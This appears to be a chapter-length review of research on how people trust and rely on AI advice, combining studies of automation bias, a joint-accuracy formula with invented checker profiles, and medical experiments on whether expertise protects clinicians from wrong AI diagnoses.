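*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared how much people with different levels of AI knowledge trusted an AI system's answers. The 205 participants were adults recruited from a US university and an online marketplace. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, along with the AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had persuasive but misleading ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. They did not have to use the answers, so the study measured stated trust and not reliance.

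Fan and colleagues describe a tendency for people who know AI better to trust misleading explanations less. Their average ratings were:

| Self-reported familiarity with AI | Correct answer | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Gap | Number of ratings (correct / misleading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not familiar at all | 4.60 | 4.68 | −0.08 | 10 / 28 |
| Slightly familiar | 4.97 | 4.31 | 0.66 | 156 / 453 |
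| Moderately familiar | 4.79 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 948 / 2,874 |
| Very familiar | 4.81 | 4.46 | 0.35 | 720 / 2,163 |
| Expert-level knowledge | 4.59 | 4.17 | 0.42 | 46 / 141 |

Trust in the misleading explanations was highest in the least familiar group and lowest among the experts, but didn't fall steadily in between. The groups at both ends of the scale were also very small. Each participant rated up to ten correct and 30 misleading explanations, so the 38 ratings in the top row appear to come from one person, and those in the bottom row from about five.

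The gap between people's ratings of correct and wrong AI answers matters more than how high the ratings are, because the gap reflects their ability to judge. Self-described AI experts rated correct answers 4.59 and wrong ones 4.17 on a seven-point scale. With so few ratings, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). People who were only slightly familiar with AI showed a larger gap. On this evidence, experts may be a little more sceptical of AI answers in general, but there is no sign that they are better at spotting wrong ones.

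Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more. Participants also gave a reason for each trust rating. When they cited the explanation, as they did for about 65% of the ratings, correct answers averaged 4.59 and wrong ones 4.53. When they cited their own prior knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. The second gap somewhat overstates the effect of prior knowledge, since people probably chose that reason for questions they found easy. Difficulty had a large effect by itself. On easy questions, correct answers averaged 4.98 and wrong ones 3.69, but on the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones (4.73 compared with 4.53).

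Formal education is a poor substitute for subject knowledge. The gap was 0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.51 for the seven participants with a doctoral or professional degree, the group in the study closest to scientists. Dermatology experiments test the effect of domain expertise more directly, because they gave wrong AI advice to participants with different amounts of training.

### A little knowledge of AI

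Even if AI expertise makes people more careful, a little knowledge might not. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

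Horowitz and Kahn tested the prediction in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong. They scored each participant's AI background from two quiz questions, exposure to news and talk about AI, programming experience and use of AI applications.

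After advice from the algorithm, people with the lowest AI background had a 20% probability of switching, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the highest. The curve has the predicted shape, but the differences are modest. The probability peaked near the average score, so the "little knowledge" linked to the most switching was roughly what an ordinary member of the public had in 2022.

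The curve measures how readily people follow advice, not how well they judge it, because it counts switches whether the advice was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn treat the 20% switching rate at the bottom as a sign of aversion to AI and the 16% rate at the top as a sign of appropriate reliance. By the same reasoning, people at the top should count as even more averse, since they switched less.

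Only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly. A high score on the index mostly means that someone has heard about AI, used it and perhaps written some code, which falls short of knowing how people build and test models. The index gives no information about people like the engineer who trained the channel model.

People who were better at the task were a little more resistant to advice in general, as Logg and colleagues' professionals had been. For each additional practice aircraft they had identified correctly, people were about one percentage point less likely to switch after the algorithm's advice, and slightly under one point less likely after a human analyst's.

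### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets study military technology and AI, and they scored higher than the public sample on every measure of AI background.

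This time the researchers considered whether the advice was correct. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the identification against a guide, and counted how often people followed wrong advice from the algorithm and how often they kept their own answer despite correct advice. They regard people who rarely do either as well calibrated.

| Response to the algorithm's advice | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
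|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the error being counted could not occur. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes toward and background in AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. By either measure, cadets overrelied on the algorithm about half as often as the public.

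Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as showing that both groups were equally inclined to reject good advice, but the counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and an algorithm advised them in about 44% of rounds. That is about 520 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the table seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right at first and kept that answer counts as having rejected correct advice. This would explain why such "rejections" are so common, and would mean that the 44% and 45% rejection rates are weak evidence about under-reliance.

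The cadets also switched more often when they read that the algorithm or analyst had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it was still in training (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

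The cadets followed the algorithm less often than the public did, even though their stated trust in AI was slightly higher, averaging 0.61 on an index from 0 to 1 compared with the public's 0.59. The index combines agreement with several statements, which hides a difference that may have mattered more. The cadets were more likely than the public to say that AI has many beneficial applications, but less likely to say that it is more accurate than humans.

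It is unclear which kind of expertise protected the cadets. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The cadets were much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52%, which is about what guessing between friend and enemy would give. People who cannot do the task have little reason to keep their own answer when advice contradicts it. Practice scores did not predict errors either, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and military training, and the cadets took part three years later, after chatbots had given many people their first direct experience of AI mistakes.

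## When a person's check improves on the AI alone

West Point cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice about half as often as the public did, but that doesn't mean a cadet using the algorithm was more accurate than the algorithm alone. People who check an AI model's answers will fix some mistakes but also reject some right answers, so checking improves accuracy only if they fix more answers than they wrongly reject.

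Four probabilities decide this:

- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is right.
- c is the chance that the person accepts a right answer.
- w is the chance that the person accepts a wrong answer.
- m is the chance that the person finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

Suppose that each case has exactly one right answer. The final answer can be right because the AI was right and the person accepted its answer, which has probability a·c. It can also be right because the AI was wrong, the person rejected its answer and then found the right one, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − w)·m. Adding the two gives:

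joint accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)·m

Rejecting a right answer adds nothing, because anybody who does so ends up with a wrong one.

### Three invented checkers

The three people below are invented, and so are their numbers. They check the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time.

| Profile | c | w | m | Joint accuracy | AI errors accepted per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential non-specialist | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 86.0% | 8.5 |
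| Discerning specialist | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 91.5% | 4 |
| Distrustful specialist | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 81.4% | 3 |
| AI alone, unchecked | – | – | – | 90.0% | 10 |

The discerning specialist's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.915, so she is the only one of the three who improves on the AI's 0.90. Out of 100 answers, she rejects about nine, six of which are wrong. The non-specialist rejects six, but 4.5 of those were right, and he can rarely correct the others. The distrustful specialist rejects about 20, of which 13.5 were right.

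The distrustful specialist accepts the fewest AI errors but has the worst accuracy. She can tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as her colleague can. The gap between c and w is 55 percentage points for her, 57 for the colleague and 10 for the non-specialist. But when the AI is usually right, keeping c high matters far more than keeping w low. Each point off c loses 0.9 right answers per 100 cases, while each point off w recovers only 0.07. Her extra suspicion lowers c by 12 points and w by 10, so she loses 10.8 right answers per 100 cases and gains 0.7. Expertise improves accuracy by widening the gap between c and w, whereas general distrust lowers both.

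### The point at which checking stops helping

A check beats the AI alone if it recovers more right answers than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)(1 − w)·m is greater than a(1 − c). Rearranged, the condition is:

a / (1 − a) < (1 − w)·m / (1 − c)

For the discerning specialist, the right-hand side is 0.42/0.03, or 14. Her check helps only if the AI gets fewer than 14 answers right for each one it gets wrong, an accuracy below about 93.3%. The distrustful specialist's check helps only below about 77%. The non-specialist's limit is about 47%, so his check improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more often than right.

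As a model improves, a good checker can therefore start to lower its accuracy, even if she checks as well as before. If the AI's accuracy reaches 97% and the discerning specialist still checks everything, she corrects 1.3 wrong answers per 100 and spoils 2.9 right ones, so joint accuracy is about 95%. She would do better to check only the cases where the AI's chance of being right is below her limit. Suppose she can pick out ten cases that contain two of the AI's three errors. The AI is right on eight of those ten, and her checks raise that to 8.6, which brings the total to 97.6 out of 100. Picking out those cases also takes knowledge of either the model or the subject.

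### When some mistakes cost more

So far all mistakes have counted equally, but an AI error that a person accepts may do more harm than other errors, because the AI and the person appear to agree and nobody has a reason to check again. A scientist who rejects a correct answer will often run another experiment, which can expose the mistake.

Suppose an accepted AI error does R times as much harm as any other error. The total harm per 100 cases is then 8.5R + 5.55 for the deferential non-specialist and 3R + 15.6 for the distrustful specialist. The two are equal when R is about 1.8, and above that the distrustful specialist does better despite her lower accuracy. Once R exceeds about 2.2, she also does better than the unchecked AI. The discerning specialist does less harm than either of them until R passes 11. Weighting errors by harm also changes the advice for the model that is right 97% of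 the time, because having the discerning specialist check every case is worthwhile if R is above about 1.9.

Joint accuracy can rise even when w also rises. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists reduced vigilance after a run of accurate outputs as one way collaboration with AI can go wrong. Suppose the model improves from 90% to 95% and the discerning specialist relaxes, so that her w doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. She now catches one AI error in five instead of three in five. Joint accuracy still rises from 91.5% to almost 93%, but the number of AI errors that get past her stays at four per 100 outputs.

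### Appropriate reliance

Researchers hope for what they call appropriate reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, adopts a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. How often a person agrees with an AI system doesn't show on its own whether they do either, because they may have copied its answer or worked out the same one themselves.

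For this reason, many experimenters record a person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that sorts the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

| | First answer right, advice wrong | First answer wrong, advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Person switches to the advice | Over-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

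The scheme is a harder test than c and w because a person who had the right answer before the AI confirmed it counts towards c, but not towards correct AI reliance.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In about a fifth of cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, but people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In about an eighth, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people mostly kept their own answer. At those average rates, people would gain about seven right answers per 100 cases and lose about three. Copying the AI every time would gain 21 and lose 13, a larger net gain.

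### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The standard reference, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

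People working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the bird images, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

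Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI, which in the formula means a wider gap between c and w. This is a guess about the cause, and Berger and colleagues' data give it little support. Berger and colleagues grouped people by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences between strong and weak performers in how they used AI advice. The strong performers were more accurate with AI, but they had also started out more accurate.

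The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The comparison with the better of the two rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and the gap shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

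Readers of *AutoAnalysis* also rely on AI output, because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An AI model from another company checked 30 more at each stage and found no wrong figures, but Vaccaro and colleagues concede that different models may make similar errors.

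Doctors show the same pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants without AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, the participant corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Wrong suggestions spoiled only one of 69 answers that had been right. These participants resemble the distrustful specialist more than the deferential non-specialist, and they lost accuracy mainly by relying too little on the AI.

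The evidence from medicine is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two eligible studies that compared diagnostic accuracy. Their pooled estimate is that doctors with a language model are 1.59 times as likely to be right as doctors without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a large decline in accuracy.

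*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on non-specialists. Its participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to several language models were far more accurate than those with only the internet, but they often scored below the best model working alone. They scored 0.253 against the best model's 0.492 on a molecular biology test, and 0.422 against 0.605 on questions about practical research. The best model is a demanding standard because a novice cannot know in advance which model will be best. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, as expected if non-specialists have limited ability to check AI answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, novices with AI beat every model alone (0.278 against 0.211 for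 the best), so non-specialists do not always lower an AI's performance.

### Answering first and comparing afterwards

Berger and colleagues also tested a way to combine people and AI without anyone having to judge advice. A person and an AI system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In simulations using answers already in their datasets, this method was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people switched to correct advice.

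However, the method lets through more of the AI's mistakes than giving people advice does. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people given advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. The method is more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but a laboratory with a high R might still prefer the advice. The method also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases. The zebrafish biologist would then have to find someone else who can judge ion channels, and if she knew such a person, she might not have needed the model.

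### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the time that checking takes. In a trial described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians answered written cases about managing patients. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. If a check takes a scientist an afternoon, she may do more good by leaving the AI's answer unchecked and testing something else.

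It also treats w as a fixed trait of the person, although w depends on which mistakes the AI makes. A specialist who learned her subject from the same papers the model was trained on may share its errors, and its wrong answers will look right to her. If shared errors raised the discerning specialist's w from 0.40 to 0.70, joint accuracy at a = 0.90 would fall to 89.4%, slightly worse than the AI alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue mathematically that once the errors of a person and an AI overlap enough, no rule that combines their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for that threshold applies only when the person and the AI are both barely better than guessing, so it gives no usable cut-off for a model that is right 90% of the time.

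The last gap is that nobody can assign a value to a or c for questions with no agreed answer, such as which of three explanations for a heart defect deserves a year's work. Long outputs cause a related problem, because a scientist may keep two paragraphs of a literature summary and rewrite the third. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers developed the usual measures mostly for models that return a single label, which a person can accept or reject. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, on tasks where they created something open-ended (g = 0.19), but worse when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

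## Experiments that gave wrong AI advice to experts and non-experts

Experimenters who test whether domain expertise helps people reject an AI model's wrong answers and keep its right ones need questions with known answers, people with different amounts of knowledge of the same subject, and AI errors they can place deliberately. Medicine offers all three. A biopsy can establish what a mole was, and training divides people into lay people, students, general practitioners and specialists. Doctors also receive AI output as advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* points out that radiology software does not diagnose patients by itself, so a physician can accept or reject what it suggests.

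The zebrafish biologist's question about her ion channel has none of these advantages. Nobody will know the answer until someone does the experiment, and few people could serve as the experts in a comparison. Medical experiments therefore provide the best-controlled evidence, but they apply to scientists only by analogy. Doctors in these experiments usually judge an image within minutes and cannot order another test, whereas scientists have more time and data and can often run their own experiment before believing a prediction.

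When the scientist reads a prediction about ion channels, she is more like a family doctor looking at a rare skin disease than a lay person, because she has scientific training and knows neighbouring subjects. We can therefore learn more about her from comparisons between medical people with more and less of the relevant knowledge than from comparisons between doctors and the public.

### X-rays, mammograms and brain scans

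Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave radiologists and physicians from other specialties advice about X-rays, some of it wrong, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a human. As in Logg and colleagues' experiments, the label helps separate trust in AI from willingness to take advice from anyone. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite the experiment as evidence that wrong AI advice misleads medical experts too. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both papers.

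In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues measured how well experience protects radiologists against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

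When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Testing radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore have shown almost no difference between the groups. Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also stresses that the most experienced mammogram readers were susceptible.

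These falls in accuracy overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the falls are measured against accuracy with right advice, not with no advice. The readers would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions even without the system. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, after a run of correct suggestions that encouraged readers to trust it. At that error rate, by the formula for joint accuracy, inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time and very experienced readers about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

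*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI, which the mammogram experiment did not do. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

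The very experienced readers may have rejected all the wrong advice partly by luck, since 30 readings per level works out at three people with ten scans each. The kind of advice could also explain why experts did better here than with mammograms. The AI marked a spot, which an experienced reader could examine and recognise as, for example, a normal widening where a small artery branches off. A suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader no specific spot to check.

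### Four ways to explain a diagnosis

The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, add people with no medical training, compare different kinds of explanation, and test whether it matters if the person or the AI answers first. The abstract reports 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The 2025 preprint also reports 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians.

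The lay people first read a short guide to recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and practised on two examples. They then saw 12 photographs each and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or a harmless nevus. The AI model's answer was wrong for two of the 12 photographs.

The physicians had a harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in up to three possible diagnoses, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or skin lymphoma. The AI model was right about 79% of the time. The physicians had six years' experience on average but were not dermatologists, so they were experts only compared with the students and the public.

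Xu and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of AI help:

- a bare prediction, with the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it
- a heat map showing which parts of the photograph contributed most to the prediction
- similar photographs that had the diagnosis the model had predicted
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images

Xu and colleagues used their own model to make the diagnosis, then asked GPT-4V to explain why the photograph showed that disease, whether or not it did. They told GPT-4V to be brief and to list only features it was certain of. When the diagnosis was wrong, people who received a written explanation were therefore reading a confident argument for the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident.

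In half of the experimental conditions, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. In the other half, they saw the advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. The before-and-after accuracy figures come from the first group, since only they gave an answer before seeing the advice.

### What explanations did to lay people

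With AI help, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI model's 83.3%. Almost all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

The averages combine the effects of right and wrong advice, which differ greatly. The first two columns of figures below show the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answer. The third shows the gap between those changes, and the last shows the corresponding gap for physicians, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants.

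| Kind of AI help | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, gap | Physicians, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 27.9 | 26.2 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 |

Among lay people, the written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with a bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. An explanation that helped people judge the AI would have increased the gain and reduced the loss. This one made people follow the AI more readily, which raised their average accuracy only because the AI was right in five cases out of six. If the effects were the same with a less accurate model, the written explanation would lower accuracy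 compared with the bare prediction once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

There is moderate evidence that written explanations are more persuasive than the other kinds. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the written explanation than with the bare prediction (p = 0.03). But when Xu and colleagues analyzed right and wrong advice separately, the written explanation did not differ significantly from any of the other kinds of help.

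Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poor written explanations still improved lay people's accuracy significantly more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs did. Those bad arguments did no harm because the answers were right, but people who are persuaded by them are likely to accept bad arguments for wrong answers too. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

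In one example, the AI model called an atypical but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and this mole was slightly irregular, so a lay person checking the photograph would have found some support for the claim. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry is normal in such a mole, but a short guide can't teach that.

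### Why the physicians lost nothing

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the photographs, and one of their three diagnoses was right for 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by about 21 and 43 percentage points. The prediction alone helped the most and the written explanation the least, the reverse of the order among lay people, but the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points with any kind of help.

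Xu and colleagues call this resilience and attribute it to the physicians' expertise. They seem to contradict this in their supplement, where they write that physicians' performance drops when the AI gives wrong advice. But that sentence is based on the 34.9-point gap in the table, which is the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice on accuracy. Right advice raised the physicians' accuracy by about 33 points and wrong advice barely lowered it, so "drop" is misleading.

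A bigger problem for the claim of resilience is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. If they would also have been right about 11.5% of the time, unaided, on the photographs the AI got wrong, copying every wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points, whereas lay people could lose up to about 70. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been overrelying on the AI, but her accuracy would not have changed.

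The small numbers make this worse. If the researchers divided the 153 physicians evenly among the eight combinations of explanation and order, each combination had about 19 physicians. Together they would have seen about 48 photographs with wrong advice and diagnosed five or six of those correctly on their own. Any estimate of how often they resisted the AI would then depend on those five or six answers.

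The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. The AI's diagnosis was right for nearly 80% of the photographs, but even with AI the physicians put the right disease first for only about 33%. They included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, often second or third. So they may have seemed to resist wrong advice partly because they were generally reluctant to replace their own first choice, rather than because they could judge the AI's.

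The written explanations helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence correspond more closely to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows when she is probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder, but they did not measure mental effort.

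Physicians' accuracy may also fall more when the model is worse. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, an AI system that was right 47% of the time widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while one that was right 84% of the time narrowed it.

Measuring only diagnostic accuracy also misses cases in which a doctor's diagnosis stays right but her plan for the patient changes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. Their accuracy in categorising the images did not fall significantly, but their decisions about what to do next got significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee chose the right category, she changed her plan for the patient to follow the AI.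 Trainees chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A biologist could similarly call a prediction doubtful and then plan a year's work around it.

### Medical students on the same task

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Judging whether a mole is a melanoma has two possible answers, so a guesser is right half the time, while naming a skin disease has hundreds of possible answers. The photographs, the AI model's accuracy and the room for error also differed. Xu and colleagues recruited the medical students to address this problem.

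The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for age, years of experience and other factors, they estimated that physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (p = 0.04). People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less. Each extra right answer on a short test of reflective thinking went with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential.

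A person can count as "deferential" in this sense without having copied the AI. Imagine a physician who ignores the AI and is right about 11.5% of the time. If she sees two photographs that the AI gets wrong, the chance that she also gets both wrong, and so counts as deferential, is 0.885², or 78%. If students who ignored the AI were right 8% of the time, 0.92², or 85%, of them would count as deferential, about six points more than the physicians. This is close to the difference that Xu and colleagues found, so weaker diagnostic skill could produce it even if students and physicians treated the AI's advice in exactly the same way.

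The same problem affects another of their findings, that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group scored 65.8% before seeing any AI advice, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Some of this difference follows from the definition, because less accurate people are more likely to miss both photographs that the AI got wrong.

Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, where Xu works, claims in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the physicians' resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience. The preprint's estimates only partly support this. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. For people with more than 20 years, the difference was only three points, and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether they were more or less deferential.

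The mammogram and aneurysm experiments are better evidence that expertise protects people from AI errors. In both, more and less experienced readers did the same task, and the experts were accurate enough to begin with that a drop in their accuracy would have been visible.

### Checking an explanation against a diagnosis

Xu and colleagues think that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind when they look at a photograph, so they compare the AI's reasons with their own and with what they learned in training. They think lay people, who have no diagnosis of their own, use the explanation to arrive at one. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people with less experience may count the explanation as evidence for the diagnosis it is meant to explain.

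Xu and colleagues also suggest why text persuades lay people more than pictures do. Heat maps are hard to interpret, and similar photographs require careful comparison, but a paragraph connects what is visible to a conclusion and leaves the reader nothing to work out. Text can also change what readers see, so someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again and find it irregular. Xu and colleagues call the result an illusion of understanding, a phrase Messeri and Crockett also use for scientists.

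The experiments are consistent with this account but did not test it, because Xu and colleagues did not record what participants were thinking. Some of the results also fit it badly. The lay people who lost 21 points had made their own diagnosis before they saw the explanation, and they gave it up. The physicians' own first diagnoses were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so a physician who checked the AI against her own diagnosis was usually checking it against an error. Having an opinion first does not seem to be enough without the knowledge to see why an explanation is weak, such as how irregular a harmless mole can be.

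The account suggests that a written justification for the 0.93 could make things worse for the zebrafish biologist. If the model gave her a paragraph about charged residues and pore structure, she would probably find it convincing, because she knows enough biology to follow it but not enough about channels to dispute it. A channel physiologist could use the same paragraph to find the mistake.

### When the AI answers first

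MIT and Columbia, both involved in the dermatology experiments, describe the physicians differently. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written for MIT, reports that wrong AI assistance did not mislead clinicians. Columbia DBMI also reports that their accuracy held steady, but adds that they became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

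The two accounts are based on different parts of the experiment. The finding that wrong advice did not lower physicians' accuracy comes from those who gave their own diagnosis first. Columbia's claim comes from comparing those physicians with the ones who saw the AI's diagnosis first. So physicians could have resisted wrong advice when they gave their own diagnosis first, but deferred to the AI when they saw its diagnosis first.

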